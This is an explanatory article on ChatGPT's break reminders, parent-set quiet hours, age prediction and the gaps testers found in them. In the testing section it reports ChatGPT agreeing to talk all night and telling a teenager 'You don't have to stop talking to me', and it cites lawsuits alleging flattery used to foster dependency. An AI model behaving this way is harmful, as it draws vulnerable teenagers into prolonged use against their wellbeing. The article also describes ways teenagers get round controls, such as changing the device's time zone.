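# ChatGPT break reminders and parent-set time limits for teenagers

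## What OpenAI announced for teenagers in July 2026

ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, is open to users from the age of 13. In July 2026, OpenAI explained on its website why it thinks teenagers should have access to ChatGPT and what it does to make that access safer. Two of the measures concern time. That month, OpenAI introduced more frequent break reminders for teenagers who stay in ChatGPT for long periods. Parents can also set hours of the day when ChatGPT does not work for their child, an option that had already been available for ten months.

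Both tools grew in stages, and the dates matter for much of what follows:

- 4 August 2025: OpenAI starts showing break reminders to ChatGPT users of all ages.
- 29 September 2025: OpenAI launches parental controls, including quiet hours, the times when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT.
- 13 and 16 July 2026: OpenAI announces more frequent break reminders for teenagers, along with two changes for parents that have nothing to do with time.
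- 18 August 2026: OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, a version for ages 13 to 17.

### What changed in July

OpenAI published *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) on 16 July. Three days earlier, it had added a note to its page about parental controls, the settings a parent can manage once parent and teenager have both agreed to link their accounts. The German edition of that page, OpenAI's *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025), has the note in English above the original launch text. The note covers the two changes for parents but not time limits.

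One of those changes lets a parent with a linked account turn on study mode, in which ChatGPT works through a problem with guiding questions instead of giving the answer. New chats then start in study mode. Teenagers could already turn it on themselves.

OpenAI also announced that it will notify parents when it bans a linked account over violence. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* describes OpenAI's published example, in which an alert about an "important update" to the child's account leads to a longer message explaining that the company has deactivated the account for breaking its rules on acts of violence. OpenAI does not intend fiction, gaming, talk about news or politics, general anger or abstract questions to trigger these notices.

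In its 16 July post, OpenAI again announced both changes and added that teenagers who spend "extended time" in ChatGPT would now get break reminders more often. It did not give the old or new interval. A month later, *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026), a CNN report carried by ABC7 San Francisco, put the trigger at 90 minutes of activity within three hours.

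So teenagers got more of the break reminders they already had. OpenAI announced the original reminders in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). Soon afterwards, it previewed parental controls in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* and listed the reminders among the features that all users had.

Quiet hours did not change in July 2026. OpenAI had already announced in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that parents could set "specific times when ChatGPT can't be used", and it mentioned the feature again in January 2026. The July post lists quiet hours in a sentence that begins "We built", along with the switches for voice mode and image generation, which were introduced at the same time as quiet hours.

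### Reminders, blocked hours and daily caps

Chatbots and social media apps use three kinds of tool to limit teenagers' time, and each requires something very different from the user.

A break reminder is a message that appears after a period of use and suggests stopping, which the user can dismiss. ChatGPT's August 2025 pop-up, for example, showed a question about whether this was a good time for a break and two buttons, one of which read "Keep chatting".

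Quiet hours are times set in advance when a linked teen account cannot use ChatGPT. A parent who enters 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. shuts the chatbot for the night. (Some other services have a softer version that the user can click past.)

A daily cap is a maximum number of minutes per day, after which access stops or the user needs a passcode or permission to continue. TikTok's 60-minute limit for teenagers is one example.

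ChatGPT has no daily time limit. OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the settings a parent can manage and their defaults. On 22 November 2026, the list included quiet hours, which were off by default, but no daily time limit. OpenAI's help page for the teen version, *ChatGPT for Teens*, still mentioned none on 3 December.

A teenager whose parent has blocked 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. can still use ChatGPT for the other fifteen hours of the day, while a teenager with a 60-minute cap and no quiet hours could use all 60 minutes at three in the morning. Parents who care about sleep therefore want quiet hours, and those who care about total use want a cap. OpenAI lets a parent add several blocks of quiet hours, so a parent could approximate a cap by blocking the whole day except for an hour after dinner. But then the parent has chosen the hour, and a teenager who needs help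 with homework at four o'clock can't use ChatGPT.

Much of the press coverage lost this distinction. Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* (2026), published the day after the post, listed "time limits set by parents" among OpenAI's safeguards. That is loosely true, but anyone who has used a phone's screen-time settings will probably take the phrase to mean a cap on minutes. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today* had already used "time limits" for the same feature at its launch in September 2025.

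Some reports also presented existing features as new. Jordan News' *ChatGPT Introduces New Parental Controls and Safety Features for Teens* presented quiet hours as part of an expansion of parental controls and said that ChatGPT would "begin" sending break reminders. The title of Priyadarshini's *ChatGPT will now remind teens to take breaks* (2026) also suggests that the reminders started that week. In August, the CNN report said that OpenAI was "adding" quiet hours, nearly eleven months after their launch. It also said that both teenagers and parents could set them, but OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) gives both that choice only for study hours. These are scheduled times when new chats start in study mode, and they don't block anything. Engadget correctly reported that parental controls with scheduled hours had arrived the year before, and that the ban notices and more frequent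 reminders were new.

OpenAI's July post causes some of the confusion because it lists old and new measures together under one heading about built-in safeguards, and readers can tell them apart only by the verb tenses.

### Why OpenAI wants teenagers on ChatGPT

OpenAI argues that teenagers will live with AI as adults and should learn to use it now, under protections made for their age. It compared a ban until adulthood with telling an earlier generation to stay off the internet until 18. Lauren Jonas, the company's head of youth and families, also said in Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that teenagers who find no safe product will go to a less safe one. OpenAI was under heavy legal pressure when it made this case. It had launched parental controls in September 2025, a month after a family sued over a teenager's suicide, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI introduces parental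 controls*. That same month the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. In April 2026 seven families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI over the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. Florida sued in June, alleging among other things that the company was getting minors addicted to a tool with "no parental oversight", and by mid-June a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). OpenAI has disputed the families' claims about suicide, and it responded to Florida by pointing to what it called industry-leading protections.

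On 14 October, after the July announcement, eight more states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as making unfounded safety claims, many of them to parents. The states also argue that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to keep people engaged and make them dependent. States had earlier made similar allegations against Meta. If they are right about OpenAI, break reminders only slightly offset the ways ChatGPT encourages people to keep using it. The courts have yet to test these allegations.

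The ban notices seem to have the most direct link to a particular case. OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account without telling the authorities, and Canadian officials summoned the company when this came out. The break reminders would be harder to tie to any single lawsuit.

OpenAI supports its argument for access with the figure that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for "learning, information, skill-building, or productivity". Those categories are so wide that one homework question would seem to count, and the figure doesn't measure how long teenagers stay or what else they do there. Jordan News reported it as about 90% of all teenagers using ChatGPT every week, which is a much larger claim. Axios cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in which nearly three-quarters of American teenagers said they used AI for companionship.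 A teenager may use the same account in both useful and worrying ways, which is a reason to prefer limits over a ban, provided that the limits work.

Jonas's point about less safe products is plausible, but it also applies to limits. A teenager locked out of ChatGPT at 10 p.m. can open a different chatbot. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, by contrast requires users to be adults. This avoids the problem of designing for teenagers but doesn't address where they go instead.

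### How an account becomes a teen account

None of these tools apply to a teenager whom OpenAI takes for an adult. Anyone who enters an age from 13 to 17 gets the teen version. For everyone else, OpenAI relies on age prediction, which estimates from account signals whether a user is under 18.

OpenAI began rolling that system out on 20 January 2026. According to the company's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates a user's age from how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is used, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. The estimate can override a birth date, so a 15-year-old who entered an adult's birthday may still get a teen account. It can also change later and move someone from the adult version to the teen one. When OpenAI is unsure of a user's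 age, it applies the teen protections.

Some adults will be treated as teenagers. They can keep using the account as it is or prove their age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction is "not perfect", but it published no error rate with that statement or in the January post, so it is unclear how many teenagers are still classified as adults.

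Since 18 August 2026, every eligible account that OpenAI identifies as a teenager's, by either route, has automatically received ChatGPT for Teens. This includes break reminders and stricter handling of subjects such as self-harm, violence and sexual content. Quiet hours apply only if the parent and teenager link their accounts and the parent then turns the feature on and chooses the times.

| Tool | Who has to act | Can the teenager still use ChatGPT? |
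|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | Nobody | Yes, after dismissing the message |
| Study hours | The teenager or a linked parent | Yes, with new chats starting in study mode |
| Parental switch for study mode | A linked parent | Yes, with new chats starting in study mode |
| Quiet hours | A linked parent | No, until the block ends |

Semafor pointed out in July that teenagers have little incentive to give their real age or to connect a parent's account. Age prediction is an imperfect way to address false ages, and it doesn't help parents connect their accounts, because a link needs the teenager's agreement and either side can end it. A 15-year-old who has never linked a parent's account can get break reminders but won't have quiet hours, even if the parents want them.

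## How ChatGPT's break reminders work and whom they reach

Break reminders are the only ChatGPT tool for limiting time that needs no setup, so they can reach teenagers whose parents have never opened the parental controls. OpenAI introduced them for all users on 4 August 2025, as a pop-up shown during "long sessions". Under the heading "Just checking in", it asked, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" The two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither button ends the session, so someone who wants a break has to close ChatGPT themselves. OpenAI didn't disclose how long a session had to last before a reminder appeared, and it promised to keep adjusting when and how the reminders were shown.

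In the post announcing the reminders, OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-4o model had in some cases failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It had recently withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable. OpenAI also wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

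But OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it hopes that satisfied users will subscribe. Break reminders do little to reduce return visits, since a teenager who closes the app after a long evening and comes back the next afternoon is still a daily user. The reminders are therefore consistent with what OpenAI says about time, but they are weak evidence for it, because a company that cared only about return visits could show them too.

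### The 90-minute trigger

OpenAI gave no number of minutes when it announced "more frequent" reminders for teenagers in July 2026. The only public figure, 90 minutes of activity within a three-hour window, comes from CNN's report of 18 August. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* gives the same figure, but it is a version of the CNN story, so it isn't a second source. The story quotes Lauren Jonas of OpenAI, which suggests that CNN got the number from the company.

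OpenAI also didn't explain in its August launch post what triggers a reminder, and its help page for the teen version mentions only "reminders that may encourage breaks". Parents who rely on those pages can't know when a reminder should appear, so they can't tell if one is missing.

It is unclear whether the 90-minute trigger already applied in July. CNN described the teen version as combining new tools with protections from the previous year, and the reminders could belong to either group. OpenAI never published the interval it used before July, so nobody outside the company can work out how much more often the "more frequent" reminders appear.

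We assume that the three hours are a rolling window. At any moment, ChatGPT would then add up the active minutes from the previous three hours.

| Pattern of use | Minutes that day | Most minutes in any three hours | Reminder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sitting of 100 minutes | 100 | 100 | Yes, after 90 minutes |
| Two 45-minute sessions, one hour apart | 90 | 90 | Yes, as the second session ends |
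| Two 45-minute sessions, two hours apart | 90 | 60 | No |
| 80 minutes every night | 80 | 80 | No |
| An hour in the morning and an hour in the evening | 120 | 60 | No |
| Five 80-minute sessions with 100-minute gaps | 400 | 80 | No |

The teenager with 80 minutes every night spends more than nine hours a week in ChatGPT and never gets a reminder. On the last row's timetable, someone could start at 8 a.m., finish at 9:20 p.m. and spend six hours and forty minutes in ChatGPT without getting one either. Hardly anyone would keep to such a timetable, but it shows how little the rule has to do with total use. Targeting concentrated use is defensible, but it is very different from capping daily use.

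If OpenAI instead uses fixed blocks, such as noon to three and three to six, a teenager who chats from two to four would have 60 minutes in each block and get no reminder, whereas a rolling window would produce one at half past three. CNN doesn't make clear which method OpenAI uses, what counts as activity (including whether reading a long answer does), or how soon a second reminder follows if the teenager carries on.

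### What outside testers saw

Testers for the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) sent nearly 2,000 prompts to the teen version of ChatGPT between 25 August and 28 September and saw two break reminders. The assessment is by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing body run by Common Sense Media and partly funded by companies whose products it rates.

Both reminders appeared in single conversations of more than 150 messages, which the institute equates to about an hour and a half. One came roughly 40% of the way through and the other roughly 60%. Testers also sent close to 400 prompts across different chats in three-hour sessions and got no reminders. The institute concluded that the reminders currently seem to depend on the length of a single chat, regardless of total time in the app.

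This is hard to reconcile with the trigger that CNN reported, because three hours of steady prompting should exceed 90 minutes of activity on any reading of the rule. The two reminders that did appear also seem too early. If the messages were evenly spaced, the reminders came after about 36 and 54 minutes. Perhaps those testers had already been active in other chats, but that would explain the early reminders only if ChatGPT adds up activity across chats, which it seemed not to do in the three-hour sessions.

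There are more mundane explanations. OpenAI may count messages as well as minutes. If the testers spread a session over several accounts, no single account may have reached 90 minutes. Two reminders are also very little evidence for a theory. Still, the institute let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors before publication and made the corrections it thought were warranted, and the finding about reminders stayed in.

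If the institute is right, what teenagers see will differ from the reported rule in the table above. A teenager who opens a new chat for each homework question could go three hours without a reminder, while one who keeps a single conversation going all evening would get one. This would track time spent less well than the reported rule, but it may better target the riskier kind of use. Common Sense Media had warned in an earlier assessment that AI "becomes less safe during extended conversations", a concern more about long exchanges on personal matters than about an evening of unrelated chemistry questions.

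Teenagers on adult accounts can get only the ordinary reminders, not the more frequent ones announced in July, until OpenAI's age prediction moves them to the teen version. The institute tested this by registering several accounts to 19-year-olds and having testers write as young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and they stated that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the age, but the age prediction never moved an account to the teen version. A week may be too short a trial, because the system also considers how long an account has existed and how its use changes over time.

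### How many teenagers ever see a reminder

On 7 October 2026, the date of the institute's assessment, OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* gave the company's first figures on how long teenagers use ChatGPT. They average under 15 minutes a day, and less than 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to the Reuters story in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

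OpenAI introduced its post as early progress on ChatGPT for Teens, which was then seven weeks old, so the figures probably come from late August and September. Reuters did not give the exact period or say whether the average covers every teen account or only those in use on a given day. This can make a large difference, because a teenager who uses ChatGPT for 50 minutes on two days a week averages 50 minutes per day of use but about 14 minutes per calendar day.

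Even with a clear denominator, an average is a poor measure of heavy use. If 90 out of 100 teenagers spend five minutes a day in ChatGPT and the other ten spend 100 minutes, the average is 14.5 minutes, which is well within OpenAI's figure.

OpenAI's average limits the share of teenagers who could reach 90 minutes in ChatGPT on a typical day. If more than one in six did, their minutes alone would push the average above 15. But the average doesn't limit the share who could reach 90 minutes at least once in a week. If every teenager spent 100 minutes in ChatGPT on Sunday and none on the other six days, the average would be about 14 minutes a day and all of them would reach the trigger. If they all spent 14 minutes every day, none would. Both extremes are very unlikely, but both are consistent with OpenAI's average.

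The 2% figure doesn't show how many teenagers should have had a reminder, because it counts only those who chat for three hours straight. Under the reported rule, a reminder is due after 90 minutes, so the figure leaves out anyone who stopped after two hours or split 90 minutes between two sessions close together. OpenAI may have chosen three hours because California's rule on reminders for minors uses that interval. Reuters' wording doesn't make clear whether "less than 2%" refers to a day, a week or the whole period since August. Even 2% may not be a small group on a service this size, since it would be 20,000 of every million teenagers.

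Most teenagers on ChatGPT probably see no break reminder on a typical day, because most don't stay on nearly long enough to get one. That is good news, but it also means that the July change did nothing for the majority. Its value depends almost entirely on a minority whose size OpenAI could publish but hasn't in these figures.

In a Pew Research Center survey covered in Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots*, 16% of American teenagers reported using AI chatbots several times a day or almost constantly. Pew counted how often teenagers used any chatbot, while OpenAI measured minutes spent in ChatGPT, so the two results don't conflict. A teenager who opens ChatGPT ten times a day for five minutes each time would belong to Pew's heaviest group and use it more than three times as long as OpenAI's average teenager. Those 50 minutes would never trigger a reminder under the 90-minute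 rule.

### What a dismissible message can do

A pop-up reminder can interrupt someone who has lost track of time. This helps because many people who stay up too late with a screen would have preferred to stop earlier, and a well-timed message gives them a reason to. It also disrupts other users little, since a teenager halfway through an essay can dismiss it and carry on, and one using ChatGPT in some distress doesn't suddenly lose access.

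The reminder can't stop a teenager who wants to continue. Readers made this point within hours of the original launch, in the comments under MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT*. One compared the pop-up to asking a five-year-old whether they were ready to stop playing Fortnite. Another compared it to the warnings on cigarette packets, which smokers read and ignore. These are jokes by anonymous commenters, but they raise a serious objection, which is that the people most attached to ChatGPT are probably the least likely to accept a suggestion to leave it. The 2025 pop-up didn't show how many minutes had passed, only that the user had been chatting "a while".

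Timing is another weakness. If long conversations become less safe, a reminder after 90 minutes comes late. A time-based trigger also doesn't depend on the subject of the conversation. Users would get the same suggestion to take a break after 90 minutes of Spanish practice as after 90 minutes about self-harm, though a user discussing self-harm needs a different kind of help.

ChatGPT's replies between break reminders can encourage users to keep talking. The institute's testers asked it "Can we talk all night?" before and after the launch of the teen version, and both times it agreed, adding a note about the importance of sleep. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it took the friends' concern seriously but also wrote, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Its replies in crisis conversations often closed with an offer to keep helping. An hour into one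 conversation about disordered eating, the app interrupted the tester with a request to rate it on the App Store. The reminders appear only once every hour and a half, so a teenager reads far more replies than reminders.

OpenAI defends the softness of the reminders as deliberate. In its July post, it described them as a way to build balanced habits while leaving teenagers free to use AI for learning and creative work. That aim is reasonable for a homework tool, but it fits less well with how the company has sometimes used the reminders to defend itself. In November 2025, Education Week (2025) printed a reply from a chatbot maker, apparently OpenAI, to an earlier Common Sense Media report. The reply listed break reminders alongside crisis hotlines and parental notifications as safeguards for "sensitive conversations". Because the reminders are triggered by elapsed time, they offer little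 protection in such conversations.

OpenAI also rejected the institute's October findings, telling Reuters that the tests did not "accurately reflect" how its safeguards for teenagers work. But its specific complaint was about alerts to parents, which it said may take hours to become active on linked accounts, so much of the testing may have finished before then. That complaint doesn't apply to break reminders, which don't require linked accounts, and Reuters reported no reply from OpenAI to the finding about reminders.

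### Do teenagers stop after a reminder?

OpenAI has published one figure on how teenagers respond to break reminders. Teenagers paused or left the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations that included a reminder, according to Geo News's report on the October release. Reuters saw this as an attempt by OpenAI to show that its measures were working.

OpenAI's "nearly half" may be a sign that the reminder works, but the figure comes without a comparison to conversations that had no reminder. A conversation that has already lasted an hour and a half might have been about to end anyway. Suppose, for simplicity, that such a conversation is equally likely to end in each further minute. If these conversations would last another eight minutes on average, about 46% would end within five minutes without a reminder, and the reminder would have almost no effect. If they would last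 another half hour on average, only about 15% would end that soon, and the reminder would account for most of the endings. Reuters' report contains nothing that helps show which case is closer to the truth.

Reuters' phrase "took a break or ended the chat" is also unclear. Reuters didn't say how long a pause must last to qualify as a break. A teenager who leaves one chat and opens another a minute later has ended a chat but hasn't spent any less time in ChatGPT. If reminders track each chat separately, as the institute believes, switching chats may also restart the count.

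OpenAI also counted conversations rather than teenagers, so someone who has a long session every night contributes far more to the total than someone who has had one since August. The "nearly half" could come mostly from teenagers who only occasionally have long sessions and were ready to stop, while the heaviest users dismiss every reminder. By OpenAI's count, the teenager was still chatting five minutes after the reminder in somewhat more than half of the conversations.

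OpenAI could settle most of this fairly easily by withholding or delaying reminders for a randomly chosen group of teen accounts for a few weeks and comparing their total minutes and late-night use with the rest. Researchers have run similar trials of pop-up messages elsewhere. OpenAI could have run such a test in July by introducing the more frequent reminders for some accounts before others. The October figures, as Reuters reported them, include neither such a comparison nor a count of the teenagers who had received a reminder.

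## Quiet hours, the time limit parents can set

A teenager can click past a break reminder but not quiet hours. However, quiet hours only work while the teenager's account is linked to a parent's, and the teenager has to accept that link and can later undo it.

### Setting a schedule

Either a parent or a teenager can send an invitation to link their accounts, and the other must accept it. On its help page about parental controls, OpenAI tells parents to open the settings menu, choose "Add family member" and enter the teenager's phone number or email address. The teenager gets a link by text or email, and the parent can't change anything until the teenager accepts.

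The parent then selects the teenager's name, turns on quiet hours and picks start and end times. Quiet hours are off by default, so linking the accounts does not set a time limit. Parents can easily miss this because linking automatically turns on other protections, including alerts about self-harm. Parents can add several blocks, such as one for the school day and another for the night. Each block also covers ChatGPT Work, the part of the service that can run code and browse websites.

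Parents can change some other settings by asking ChatGPT and approving the change, but they must manage quiet hours in the settings menu. OpenAI's instructions mention no separate schedule for weekends, so a family with later bedtimes on Saturdays may have to edit the times by hand. A parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent at a time, so when separated parents share custody, only one can set the hours, and those hours apply in both homes.

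Sources disagree on whether teenagers can set quiet hours for themselves. The Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 assessment says that teenagers without a linked parent must set their own, which fits CNN's report in August. But OpenAI offers teenagers that choice only for study hours, and its parental-controls page describes quiet hours only as something a parent sets. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026) also says they are available only on linked accounts. The institute doesn't report setting quiet hours from an unlinked account, so OpenAI's description is probably right. If so, a 16-year-old who wanted to be locked out at night would need a parent to arrange it.

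### What a schedule covers on an ordinary evening

Suppose a parent has set quiet hours from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and study hours from 4 to 6 p.m. Their 15-year-old uses ChatGPT for two hours of homework, then chats with it for two more hours after dinner.

| Time | What the teenager does | What the schedules do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 p.m. | Starts new chats for homework | Study hours start the chats in study mode |
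| 6 to 8 p.m. | Eats dinner and sees friends | Nothing |
| 8 to 10 p.m. | Chats about a video game | Nothing |
| 10 p.m. | Tries to continue | Quiet hours block ChatGPT |
| 7 a.m. | Opens ChatGPT before school | Nothing, because the block has ended |

The teenager has spent four hours in ChatGPT without breaking a rule. Doing the same every school day would total 20 hours a week. Based on the trigger CNN reported, ChatGPT should show a break reminder in each of the two sittings, but the teenager could dismiss both.

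Starting quiet hours at 8 p.m. would prevent the second session at its usual time, but the teenager could move it to 6 p.m. A schedule reduces total use only if the teenager doesn't make up the lost time earlier in the day. Blocking late-night use may often reduce the total, since a teenager who chats in bed at midnight may have no other free hour for it.

A daily cap would deal with the four hours directly, but OpenAI still doesn't list one. It revised its help page between late October and 1 December 2026, adding alerts about violent conversations and suspended accounts. The time settings listed there did not change.

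Study hours block nothing, but they are easy to mistake for a time limit because parents set them in much the same way as quiet hours. They don't apply to projects, which group related chats, or to GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT. The institute found that ChatGPT applies study hours by putting "@study" at the start of the teenager's messages. A teenager can delete that prefix once per chat to return to ordinary ChatGPT, which completed every assignment in the institute's tests. Even without deleting the prefix, the teenager may get a pop-up with a "Show me the answer" button. It appeared in 43% of responses to homework requests on a 13-year-old's linked account with study hours on.

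A parent who wants the teenager off ChatGPT between four and six therefore needs to set quiet hours for that time too, but this blocks tutoring as well as shortcuts.

### Choosing hours without seeing the use

Parents have to choose these times with very little information from ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't let them see a linked teenager's conversations, chat history or real-time activity, and the parental controls include no report of how long the teenager spends in ChatGPT each week.

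The lack of usage data matters less for a night block than for an afternoon one. Parents usually know when school starts and roughly how much sleep their child needs, so they can pick a bedtime without it. In the afternoon, they can't tell whether their child spent an hour in ChatGPT on an essay or on idle conversation, and a block would stop both.

Parents also can't use the controls to find out whether the schedule worked. A teenager may have gone to sleep at ten, moved the same chats to the afternoon or switched to another service. Parents can ask, or check the screen-time report on the teenager's phone, though that report won't include ChatGPT use on a school laptop.

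OpenAI has good reason to keep conversations private, since teenagers may ask ChatGPT about things they aren't ready to discuss at home. But it could show parents how many minutes their teenager uses ChatGPT each week, and perhaps the share of use after 10 p.m., without revealing what the teenager wrote.

### Whether the block holds

The Youth AI Safety Institute sent more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT for its assessment. Testers ran about half of them between 13 July and 17 August 2026, before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, and the rest after the launch. They worked from the San Francisco area, and only some of their teen accounts had a linked parent.

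The institute tested both of ChatGPT's tools for limiting time. Break reminders hardly ever appeared, but quiet hours mostly worked. When the scheduled time came, the app shut down and showed a message saying that the parent had set quiet hours, and the teenager could not open a chat.

The institute found one way around the block on the linked account, which was changing the device's time zone. At 11 p.m. in San Francisco in September, it is 3 p.m. in Tokyo. If the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., a teenager in San Francisco can use ChatGPT again at 11 p.m. by setting the phone to Tokyo time.

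Following the device's clock makes sense because a family that flies from California to New York probably wants the block to start at 10 p.m. New York time. But it also lets a teenager move the limit by changing the device's time zone. Where this works, it takes a few taps and no technical skill. The institute didn't say how many devices it tried, so the trick may not work on every device. It recommends that OpenAI enforce the hours according to the parent's schedule instead.

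The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it is safe for them. That rating is little evidence of how well quiet hours work, because the institute's most serious criticisms concern conversations about suicide, psychosis and eating disorders, in which ChatGPT often failed to direct teenagers to help. The weakness in quiet hours contributed to a poor score on a separate principle, which includes keeping parents and other adults involved.

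An earlier test offers less evidence about time limits. In November 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a non-profit, published *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, an evaluation of the original controls by Lyonne Zhu, a policy fellow at FOSI. Zhu used a simulated teen account and reported problems with age checks, delayed enforcement, risky content and purchases inside chats. Malwarebytes quotes the conclusion that the protections were "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content".

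FOSI's summary of the evaluation doesn't give the number of prompts or the length of the delays, and it doesn't mention quiet hours or break reminders. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) points out that the test also predates ChatGPT for Teens, so it can't show how the current version performs. Still, the controls remain optional, and OpenAI itself warns of delays.

### Delays in linking and in changing settings

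OpenAI warns parents that some changes may not take effect immediately and that a setting may apply only to new conversations. It doesn't say whether this applies to quiet hours. If it does, a block that a parent adds at 9:55 p.m. might not end a chat that is already open. It would be safer to set the schedule earlier in the day and check that night that it works.

The first evening may also be a problem, because linking accounts can take time. This came up in a dispute over the institute's tests of OpenAI's alerts to parents. Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts, then held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The conversations lasted from less than five minutes to an hour, and the institute received no alerts from any of them.

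*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, also reported that OpenAI blamed the delay in activating parental controls. The institute stood by its findings and replied that some of the links were more than three hours old. It had also used another linked account for several weeks after the launch, and 450 prompts about mental health on that account produced only two alerts, which a delay of a few hours at the start can't explain.

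OpenAI has described the delay in two ways. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), a company representative said that linking can take several hours because OpenAI first checks the parent's identity, though it is often much faster. But on its help page, OpenAI says the wait comes after linking and mentions it only for alerts. A parent who sends an invitation after dinner might be able to start quiet hours that night if only the alerts are delayed, but not if linking itself takes hours.

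Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, its objection doesn't undermine the institute's finding about quiet hours. The testers saw the block working before they got around it, so the controls on that account must have been active. The replies printed by ABC News and Tech Times UK don't address the time-zone trick.

### The teenager's right to unlink

A teenager can also end the schedule openly by unlinking the accounts. The parent then loses control of the settings and gets a notification from OpenAI. To restore the schedule, the parent has to send a new invitation, and the teenager has to accept it.

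So quiet hours last only as long as the teenager accepts them or wants to avoid the conversation that follows the notification. The notification may be enough if the parent reads it and reacts, but a parent who is asleep at 11 p.m. won't see it until morning. The institute did not report trying to unlink an account during quiet hours, so it is unclear whether a teenager can do so from an app that is already blocked.

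When it launched parental controls, OpenAI gave no reason for letting teenagers unlink their accounts, and its current help page doesn't give one either. The closest is a comment in Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) by Lauren Jonas, then OpenAI's head of youth wellbeing, who said the company wanted to "balance teen privacy" with giving parents enough information to act. That explains why parents get alerts instead of transcripts, but not why teenagers can end quiet hours by unlinking.

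There is a better argument for it, which OpenAI hasn't made. Tech Times UK reported that the company's representative, in defending its identity checks, raised the danger of linking a teenager to "the wrong parent" or to someone with bad intentions. A teenager linked to such a person, or to a real parent who is abusive, needs to be able to end the link without that person's consent.

OpenAI could keep letting teenagers unlink their accounts but make unlinking less useful to one who only wants to stay up late. For example, unlinking could immediately end the parent's alerts and access to settings but leave that night's quiet hours in place until morning.

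Linking also ends when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or older. OpenAI then notifies both sides and removes the parental controls. It acknowledges that this can happen too soon. The parent may then be able to send another invitation, but the teenager has to accept again. A 16-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult could therefore lose quiet hours without trying to remove them.

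### Second accounts and other chatbots

Unlinking the account alerts the parent, but a teenager can avoid the alert by keeping the linked account and using ChatGPT outside it. When the controls were new, Consumer Reports noted that children could sign up again with a different email address or use ChatGPT without logging in. In both cases, the parent's settings page would still show a linked account with quiet hours on.

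Age prediction only partly solves this problem. Even if it moves the second account to the teen version, ChatGPT can't apply the parent's quiet hours because the new account isn't linked to the parent. If the teenager registers as an adult and the system doesn't detect this, as happened throughout the institute's week-long test, the second account also lacks the teen protections.

Switching to another chatbot takes even less effort, since the teenager may already have one on the same phone, and OpenAI can't do much about that. A parent who wants no chatbot use after 10 p.m. has to set limits on each service, block the apps through the phone's own controls or keep the phone out of the bedroom. Keeping the phone out also prevents the time-zone trick and the use of a second account, unless the teenager has a laptop there.

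Quiet hours can still help a teenager who broadly accepts a 10 p.m. bedtime but tends to lose track of time. The block will stop them, and they may well go to sleep. The workarounds matter most for a teenager who is determined to continue, and whose parents may be the most worried.

### Criticism of relying on parents

Several child-safety specialists object more to making parents responsible for quiet hours than to the details of the feature. Drawing on experience with social media, Torney and Radesky (2026) argue in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or don't adopt them. They also ask how many parents and teenagers have linked their accounts, which is discussed in the section on how many families use parental controls.

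Robbie Torney is a senior director at Common Sense Media, which advised OpenAI on the controls. In 2025 OpenAI's launch post quoted Torney calling the controls "a good starting point", while Consumer Reports quoted Torney warning that savvy teenagers could easily bypass them. These comments are compatible, because a control can be worth having for the families that use it and still be a poor main safeguard for everyone else.

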